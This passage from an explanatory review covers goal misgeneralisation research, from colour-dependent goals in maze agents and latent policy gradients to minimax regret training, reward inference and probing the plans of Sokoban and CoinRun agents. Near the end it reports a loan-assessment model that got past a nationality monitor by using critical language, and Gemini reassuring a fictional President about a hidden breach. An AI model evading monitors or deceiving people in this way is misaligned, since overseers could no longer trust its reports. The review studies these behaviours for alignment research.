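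In the new maze, every object was visible and had a pure colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

When agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, again mostly without loss of skill.

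The agents learned different goals because of how they see colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either the red grid or the green grid, and training rewards both equally. An agent that relies on the green grid can't tell a green line from a yellow one, so it heads for the line. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line against a black background, but it can see the yellow gem. So the same training left some agents looking for lines that show up in green and others looking for things that show up in red, and which of the two an agent learned was arbitrary.

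To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

The mechanism therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape as well. Agents trained on a red line had only one grid to use, so they should all have gone to a yellow line rather than a red gem, but they split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

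They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. White appears in all three grids, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than chance when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

These results are compatible with what Langosco and colleagues reported. Most agents in the simpler maze also chose the gem over the red line, so agents trained from a handful of seeds would usually make the same choice, but such a small sample would probably miss the exceptions. If one training run in 512 produces an agent like the one that preferred white gems, a team that trains ten agents has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model that many times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude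 that a finding about one trained model may not hold for the next, even if only the seed changes.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Agents can also learn different goals because of what they learned before. Developers usually train today's AI systems in several stages, so two systems could have the same final stage but different earlier ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how much the earlier training matters.

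Brown and Young trained agents to move through small random mazes and reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from the eight red and black objects, which made 96 more agents and 108 in all. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

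No training maze had ever required a choice between two rewarded objects, so the agents might have chosen haphazardly. To see whether they did, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that rates chess players. They gave each object a score V for each agent, so that the agent should choose object a over object b with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_a − V_b)/400)).

Scores like these can only fit an agent whose preferences are consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose a over b, b over c and c over a. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

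Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. Object size may partly explain the difference between the studies, since Brown and Young's objects were up to 16 pixels across and those in the older maze were often only a few pixels in total. Neither study shows that agents in general choose by colour, or by shape.

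Goals learned early in training persisted after later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds to other objects. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern as a group. An agent given only the same training on the cross had no such preferences.

The effect was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that first learned to pursue a red object of another shape and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Some of these agents hardly needed the second stage. Their reward didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature they were already pursuing. For goals with a shared feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences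 considerably.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without examining the agent. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those.

The model describes each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not. A second list, w, contains the ten numbers that stand for the agent. The agent's value for an object is

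v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

With two objects, the model divides the probability between the first, the second and neither in the ratio of e^(v₁), e^(v₂) and 1.

The simulated training then adjusts w in small steps so as to increase

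J = p + τh(p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. In the second, h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and τ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The second term keeps p below 1 to reflect that real agents sometimes fail. Each step changes w in proportion to (1 − τv)p(1 − p), so the goal's value v rises until it reaches 1/τ. If there is a second stage of training, it starts with the w from the end of the first.

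Finally, Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, until the predicted choices matched the real ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these numbers.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose that all features gain value at the same rate, that training on one never affects another, and that every value starts at 0. Let 1/τ be 1.4, which is close to what Brown and Young found. The agent then reaches a lone goal about 80 per cent of the time. Training on a red cross has to bring its two features to a total of 1.4, so each gets 0.7. The table gives the final values for this agent and for three agents trained in two stages.

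| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the blue diamond keeps its full value because the agent never meets one in the second stage, so it never loses anything by wanting one. In the third row, red is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins. The red cross needs only another 0.7, which is split between red and the cross shape, so the cross shape ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. This agent values a red diamond at 1.75 and a red cross at 1.4, so it would prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on. The last two rows differ only in the order of the stages.

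The fitted model predicted the agents' choices much better than guessing did. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The model's average error was 0.151, against 0.368 for guessing and 0.204 for a version given only the last stage of training. When they fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and used it on agents with two, the error was 0.185, about half that of guessing. A version without the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, nearly as low as the full model's, so order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation.

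Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single seed. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek make the single seed a concern, because a difference between any two agents could be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable. Ten features in a maze are also very different from the values of a language model, which Brown and Young ultimately hope to understand.

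### Goals that training cannot separate

A general condition lies behind many of these cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between them if

the optimal policies for U = the optimal policies for Ũ

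in every set of circumstances that training includes. In the grid, "reach the coin" and "reach the corner" meet this condition as long as the coin stays in the corner, because all 70 shortest routes are optimal for both. However well an agent does in training, its score can't show which of the two it has learned.

Suppose that a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a Ũ that leads to very different behaviour elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations. Better training scores cannot prevent this, because the agent's scores are already optimal.

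In another of their examples, developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer made mistakes in training that the system could learn to predict, then predicting the engineer's verdicts fits the training data better than predicting correctness, and a perfectly capable system will reproduce the mistakes.

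The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some goals over others. Brown and Young's agents, for instance, tended towards shape, and a bias like this could favour the intended goal as easily as a proxy. According to Shah and colleagues, when two settings of a network's weights do equally well in training, inductive biases and chance determine which one training produces. Chance alone seems to have determined the choice between the red grid and the green grid.

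Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward isn't fully ambiguous. In the grid with monsters, the agents trained on short episodes ate some apples and never earned anything for a shield. They therefore had evidence about what the reward was for, but that evidence affected their score too little to correct their goal.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary training, which aims for the best average score over a fixed mix of levels, can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal if too few levels separate the proxy from the true goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursued the proxy there could do badly by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let scores run from 0 to 1.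 An agent that always pursues the proxy can lose at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training is never perfect, so its result can fall short of the best average by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce the agent that always pursues the proxy. For example, this can happen if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing and the tolerated shortfall is 2 per cent.

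Their remedy is to change what training aims for. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible score there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. In practice, one part of the program keeps searching for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a great deal when it isn't, so the search keeps moving the cheese away until the mouse learns to follow it.

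Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee covers rare levels, which have little effect on an average score.

They tested the idea in three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, but the dish was sometimes elsewhere. The third had keys and chests. Ordinary training learned the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had needed only 2 per cent in CoinRun, so the threshold evidently varies a lot between tasks.

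The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner game, all of them learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest method replayed high-regret levels, edited them to make similar ones, and calculated the exact best possible score on each level. It learned the right goal in all three games even when only one in 100,000 of the levels it drew on was a distinguishing level.

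That exact calculation is possible in a small grid but not in most real tasks, where the program has to estimate the best possible score from the best one so far. In the game with keys and chests, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training when it used these estimates. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck on a level with few chests, so the program underestimated the regret on those levels and rarely chose them, although they were the ones that mattered. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) confirms that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Its new estimate identifies them more reliably, but it was designed to improve generalisation overall, not to address proxy goals in particular.

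The search also has to be able to reach a distinguishing level. When training started with no such levels and the edits couldn't create any, even the regret-based methods learned the wrong goal. When the edits could move the cheese out of the corner, the editing method could succeed without any distinguishing levels at the start. Designers therefore don't have to know the proxy in advance, but they need a simulator broad enough to contain the cases that would expose it.

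The reward also has to be correct in those rare cases. This is easy in a maze, where the agent should be rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real reward functions may well be wrong in rare cases, because their designers weren't thinking of them. The designers of the Lego task had not thought about an upside-down block until they saw one, and a search for high regret under their reward would have found nothing to correct.

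## Can an agent's goal be read from its behaviour?

When the coin in CoinRun was moved, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. This shows that the agent wasn't doing what its designers wanted, but it doesn't show why. Its goal may have been to reach the end of the level, which it did skilfully even though that was the wrong goal. Or its goal may have been to get the coin, as intended, and it mistook the end of the level for the place where coins are. The agent would run to the same place in either case, so anyone who judges systems by their goals needs some way to choose between these explanations.

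### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how general the problem is. The paper is about people, but its mathematics applies to any agent. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine observes what someone does and infers the reward function behind it, usually so that it can help. But people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer their mistakes along with their wishes.

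Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. Given a reward for coins, a perfect planner returns the best policy for getting coins, and a poor one returns something worse. The observer wants to work out the planner p and the reward R from the policy π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would add nothing.

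Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p_π be the planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns π. Then p_π(R) = π for every R. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the pairs that fit degenerate because they are so artificial. Agent A from the grid illustrates them. Its policy is to move right in the first four columns and up in the fifth. Let R_A be a reward function that gives 1 point for the move A makes in each square and 0 for any other move. At the starting square, (1,1), the three explanations look like this.

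| Planner and reward | Reward for moving right | Reward for any other move | How the planner chooses | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Follows A's rule regardless of reward | Right |
| Greedy planner, R_A | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Right |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_A | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Right |

The same thing happens in every other square, with "up" in place of "right" in the fifth column. So A's moves can be explained without reference to the corner or the coin. A may want nothing, it may want to make exactly these moves and always succeed, or it may want to avoid them and always fail.

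More test environments would not resolve this ambiguity, because whatever A does in a new grid, an observer can construct the three degenerate pairs again. They do remove a different ambiguity, in which two goals call for the same behaviour in the environments seen so far. Putting the coin at (2,4) shows that A doesn't behave like a skilled coin-seeker, but it doesn't show whether A lacks the desire for the coin or the skill to reach it.

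A machine that tries to help could do badly because of this ignorance. Suppose it has to choose a policy for someone whose reward function could be anything. For a given reward function R, let M be the best achievable score, m the worst, and v the score of the machine's policy, which falls short of the best by M − v. If the person's reward function is really −R, the best achievable score is −m and the policy scores −v, so it falls short by v − m. These two shortfalls add up to M − m, which is the worst policy's shortfall under either reward function. So whatever policy the machine chooses, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

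### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. Its program needs only a short addition, an instruction to apply p to R, to produce π itself. Another short addition turns π into a degenerate pair, for instance "ignore the reward and do this". So

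K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the small length of the additions. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of a human being is much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to state how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann label this part of their argument a conjecture.

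Critics of the conjecture point out that similar reasoning would undermine physics. The history of the universe fits ordinary laws and initial conditions, but also an empty void plus a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few physicists would stop trusting simplicity because of this. A sensible account of a person could also be very long and still be the shortest available, since human behaviour is complicated. This objection seems fair, and the conjecture may be wrong.

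This objection has less force against another result in the paper. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out and take only a few more symbols to write, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who wants something and is fairly good at getting it from a person who wants the exact opposite and is nearly always wrong. A double negative in the laws of physics would be harmless because it wouldn't change the predictions. It doesn't change them here either, but a machine that acted on the wrong pair would work against the person it was meant to help.

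Choosing between such pairs requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. One is that people are not wrong about nearly everything. Another is that paying more for nicer chocolate reflects a preference, while paying more because of a social security number is a mistake. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many such assumptions.

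Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that an agent picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(value). Mistakes are then random, and serious ones are rare. The assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Under it, a chess beginner who loses the queen to the same trap in every game would appear to want to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

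### What people know besides behaviour

The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to score goals and capabilities separately. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed splitting a system's robustness in new situations into two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment, but had no obvious way to measure either. A commenter suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system to do equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps this took. But the inferred reward could be like R_A, which counts whatever the system did as perfect.

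Another participant asked why two quantities were better than one if a policy doesn't divide into a planner and a reward. A researcher who had worked on *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a paper about robot planning, replied that the theorem rules out only a naive division, based on observed behaviour with no further assumptions. In practice, people can often tell whether someone is failing through incompetence or bad intentions, and experimenters can find out more about a model by prompting it differently or fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further.

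Goals are easiest to tell apart from skills in robots, because engineers often write the two separately. The goal is a cost function for the robot to minimise, and the skill is a planner that searches for a good route. If the planner looks only a short way ahead, the robot may do badly by its own cost function. The engineers can let it look further and see whether it improves. Training is not designed to give a neural network two such parts, though the network may contain something similar.

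A model that fails a set of maths problems but solves them when the prompt asks for an expert's answer evidently had the skill all along. But prompting is weaker evidence about the model's goal than it first appears, because answers to other prompts are just more behaviour. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers every situation, including every prompt, so the theorem would apply even to a complete record of the model's answers to all possible prompts.

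Fine-tuning goes beyond the policy because it changes the policy. If fifty examples are enough to make a model solve problems it always failed before, it is hard to believe that it learned the whole skill from those fifty. A sceptic could treat the model and its training procedure as one large system and apply the theorem again, but general experience of how much fifty examples can teach makes the sceptic's explanation implausible.

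So the reply does show that the theorem doesn't make the division impossible in practice. It still relies on assumptions about what prompts and training do, but researchers can test these on other models, which is better than having to assume what is rational.

Goals may be easy to infer in a suitable setting. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy in inferring agents' motivations in a navigation task, but accuracy below 50% for their belief systems. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because an accuracy score requires a set of possible answers, and that set excludes reward functions like R_A from the start.

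### Is it an agent or a device?

Langosco and colleagues built such a restriction into their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They adapted a test by Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions that an observer sees. Either an *agent* with some reward function R produced it, or a *device* did, meaning a fixed rule d that serves no goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

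p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η states how likely each reward function or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, the agent explanation fits its trajectories better.

A simplified calculation for the five-by-five grid shows how this works. Suppose an agent wants to reach one of the 24 squares other than its starting square, all equally likely, and takes a random shortest route there. A's route is one of 70 shortest routes to the corner, so its probability is 1/24 × 1/70, or 1 in 1,680. Now suppose the route came from a device with a random move assigned to each square. The route needs eight particular moves, each with a 1 in 4 chance, so its probability is 1 in 4⁸, or 1 in 65,536. A's route is therefore about 39 times more probable if an agent produced it. For a winding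 route that is not the shortest way to any square, the device would be the better explanation, because no agent of this kind would take it.

Langosco and colleagues ran their version of the test in a gridworld, and it separated the policies as they intended. One policy found the goal wherever it was, and another reliably went to where the goal had been in training. The test gave each a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of being an agent. A third policy, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, received about 7 per cent.

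The result depends on which goals are on the list. Langosco and colleagues allowed one reward function for each accessible square. If they had added functions like R_A, which reward an agent for doing whatever it does, they could have described any device as an agent. The list also leaves out an agent that wants the coin but believes that coins are always in the corner. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing useful prior probabilities for goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

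### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise tests like this for considering only what a system actually does. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but nobody thinks it is trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size, whereas a person who wanted to block the pipe would look for a bigger rock. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

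In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It moves in the direction it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Researchers can then change how this world works, let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and see what it does.

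| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | Chance if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left after either change. A mouse that just wants to be on the right will ignore the cheese, but it will still switch when the ice gets worse, because trying to go left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of trying to go right will not switch in either case.

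Kenton and colleagues add a test for whether a system values something for its own sake. Researchers could make the cheese equally likely to arrive wherever the mouse goes. The cheese-seeking mouse would then stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

Most trained policies would fail the basic test. Their weights no longer change, so they would act as before if someone swapped the effects of "left" and "right". Kenton and colleagues accept that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition. They compare it with a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the policy and its training process together as the agent.

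This is a reasonable account of where simple systems get their apparent purpose, but it makes the test less useful for finding a learned goal. If researchers moved the coin in CoinRun and retrained the agent from scratch, the new agent would go to the coin's new location. The test would show that the training process as a whole is directed at the coin, but that is the given goal, which nobody doubted. The learned goal belongs to the frozen policy that runs past the coin, and by this definition that policy is generally not an agent.

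The method makes normative assumptions too. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents and what they value if every agent responds to each change in the best possible way. This condition is needed because an agent that wanted to avoid cheese but always chose the worst way to do so would behave exactly like the cheese-seeking mouse in every experiment.

### Language models, whose beliefs are uncertain too

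What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that its goal is the best average outcome for patients and that it has learned the exact effects of both treatments. Blood pressure also affects the disease, and some patients then start taking another drug that holds theirs at a fixed level. The AI might have either of two internal models of the disease that both fit everything it has seen.

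| Patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new drug, both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the new drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the new drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The AI would choose treatment 1 under one model and treatment 0 under the other, though its goal is the same. Bellot and colleagues also calculate that, across all the models that fit, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In other cases the whole range is above or below zero, so the observer can predict that the AI will avoid a certain decision without knowing which model it has.

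An observer may know neither a language model's goal nor its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) starts from the common-sense idea that beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two of them helps us work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. But nobody is sure what drives, if any, to assume a language model has, and its beliefs change easily with the context.

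One example comes from a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent at a facility under the White House. There has been a breach that the agent would rather hide, and the President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured the President that everything was secure and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The model may have been trying to deceive someone, or to write a good scene for a user who had asked for one.

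Changing the prompt doesn't always settle such questions. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing in scenarios like this one, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. In another experiment, they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and it was then very hard to get it to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts really change what a model believes. This weakens the case for using prompts to tell goals from skills, since a new prompt can change the beliefs that the experimenter wanted to hold fixed.

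Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Researchers can train a model on documents that assert a false fact, so that they start with a known belief. But they still have to check whether the model believes it, using the same methods they would use on any other model.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. It earned reward for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues suspect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but think that finding out would take careful experiments with varied situations.

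Systems that use tools may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because researchers can compare what the systems do with what they say. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs as well as the facts. An agent with a mistaken map can therefore still count as pursuing its goal. The paper also treats the usual assumptions about noisy rationality as unlikely to hold for such agents.

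### How much depends on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. Any score for how goal-directed a system is reflects how well the system fits the observer's formal model, and observers can reasonably choose different models. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally useless for getting some, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. If one mouse sees another walk away from cheese, the other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

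The tests above support this. Langosco and colleagues needed a list of possible goals, and Kenton and colleagues needed agents that always respond in the best way. But some choices of model are still better than others, because they make different predictions. If an agent wants the coin but is wrong about where it is, showing it the coin should change its route, whereas if it wants to reach the end of the level, seeing the coin should make no difference.

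The CoinRun agent usually ran past the coin, even though the coin was on its screen. Someone could still maintain that the agent wanted the coin but couldn't recognise it away from the wall. They could keep attributing defects to its planner until no information would correct the agent's mistake. They would then make the same predictions as someone who thinks the agent wants to reach the end of the level, and its designers would have the same reason to retrain it.

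## Is the goal stored separately from the skill inside a trained network?

The designers of the CoinRun agent have to retrain it to correct it, because nobody knows which of its weights send it to the end of the level. If its goal were stored in a separate part of the network, they could replace that part and keep the agent's skill at avoiding enemies. They could also look up the goal in the network instead of guessing it from the agent's behaviour.

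The claim that goals and skills are separate can mean that we can *describe* them separately or, much more strongly, that they are separate *parts* of the network. Brown and Young's scores describe goals separately, since they predict which object a maze agent will choose without modelling how it finds its way. But a separate description doesn't imply separate parts. We can state a car's top speed and fuel consumption separately, though the car doesn't have a separate part for each. Separate descriptions are also easy to find, since many pairs of reward and planner fit any given behaviour.

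Experiments can test the stronger claim. If the goal and the skill are separate, researchers should be able to change either one without affecting the other.

### Two ways to play Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a Sokoban program with separate parts: a perfect model of the game, a procedure that searched through possible moves in that model, and a value network that judged the positions the search reached. Its programmers could have kept the search and swapped in a value network trained on some other objective. But the value network's judgements reflected an earlier agent's skill as well as the aim of the game. The network had learned from 100 million positions played by that agent,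 which solved only about 60 per cent of its levels, and it predicted the reward that agent would go on to collect.

Other Sokoban agents have no built-in model or search, only a single network whose weights are all trained together. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that such a network can still learn to plan. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted which squares the agent would later step on and which way it would push the boxes.

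To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never take. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels when the edit concerned its own path, depending on the layer edited, and in 56 to 81 per cent when the edit concerned a box's path. Random edits succeeded much less often. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so these edits changed the agent's method without changing its goal.

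*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers found that 59 channels hold planned paths and 8 hold the positions of objects, mainly the targets, but they could not interpret 21 others. Certain learned weights extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cut a path back when it meets an obstacle. The researchers improved the network's skill without changing its goal by multiplying these weights by 1.4. The network could then hold longer paths in place, and it solved a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

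The goal is harder to locate. Even the channels that look like the best candidate, those that mark the targets, only record where the targets are. An agent whose goal was to keep boxes off the targets would need the same record. The network seems to push boxes onto targets because it extends its paths from the targets, which is part of how it plans.

### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with an *actor-critic* method, so it has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the actor learns to favour actions that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. The critic might therefore hold the goal and the actor the skill.

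Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

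So the two parts had learned different proxies, "at the wall" for the critic and "further right" for the actor. This also counts against the idea that the agent wants its reward and wrongly believes it will get it at the wall. The critic's prediction is the closest thing in the network to such a belief, and the actor didn't act on it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises because an actor needs features for choosing actions and a critic needs features for predicting reward, and these are related but not identical. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) found that actors and critics with separate representations specialise in this way. In CoinRun, for example, moving right is almost always a good action, while seeing the wall helps predict that reward is near.

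It is therefore unclear what "the" goal of this agent is. The actor's proxy matters most for predicting what the trained agent will do, because the critic does not affect its moves after training. The critic matters again if training continues, or if a program uses the critic's value estimates to guide a search, as AlphaGo did. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the true values.

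### Editing the cheese

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent used one of the mouse networks from the maze experiments. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner forked at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

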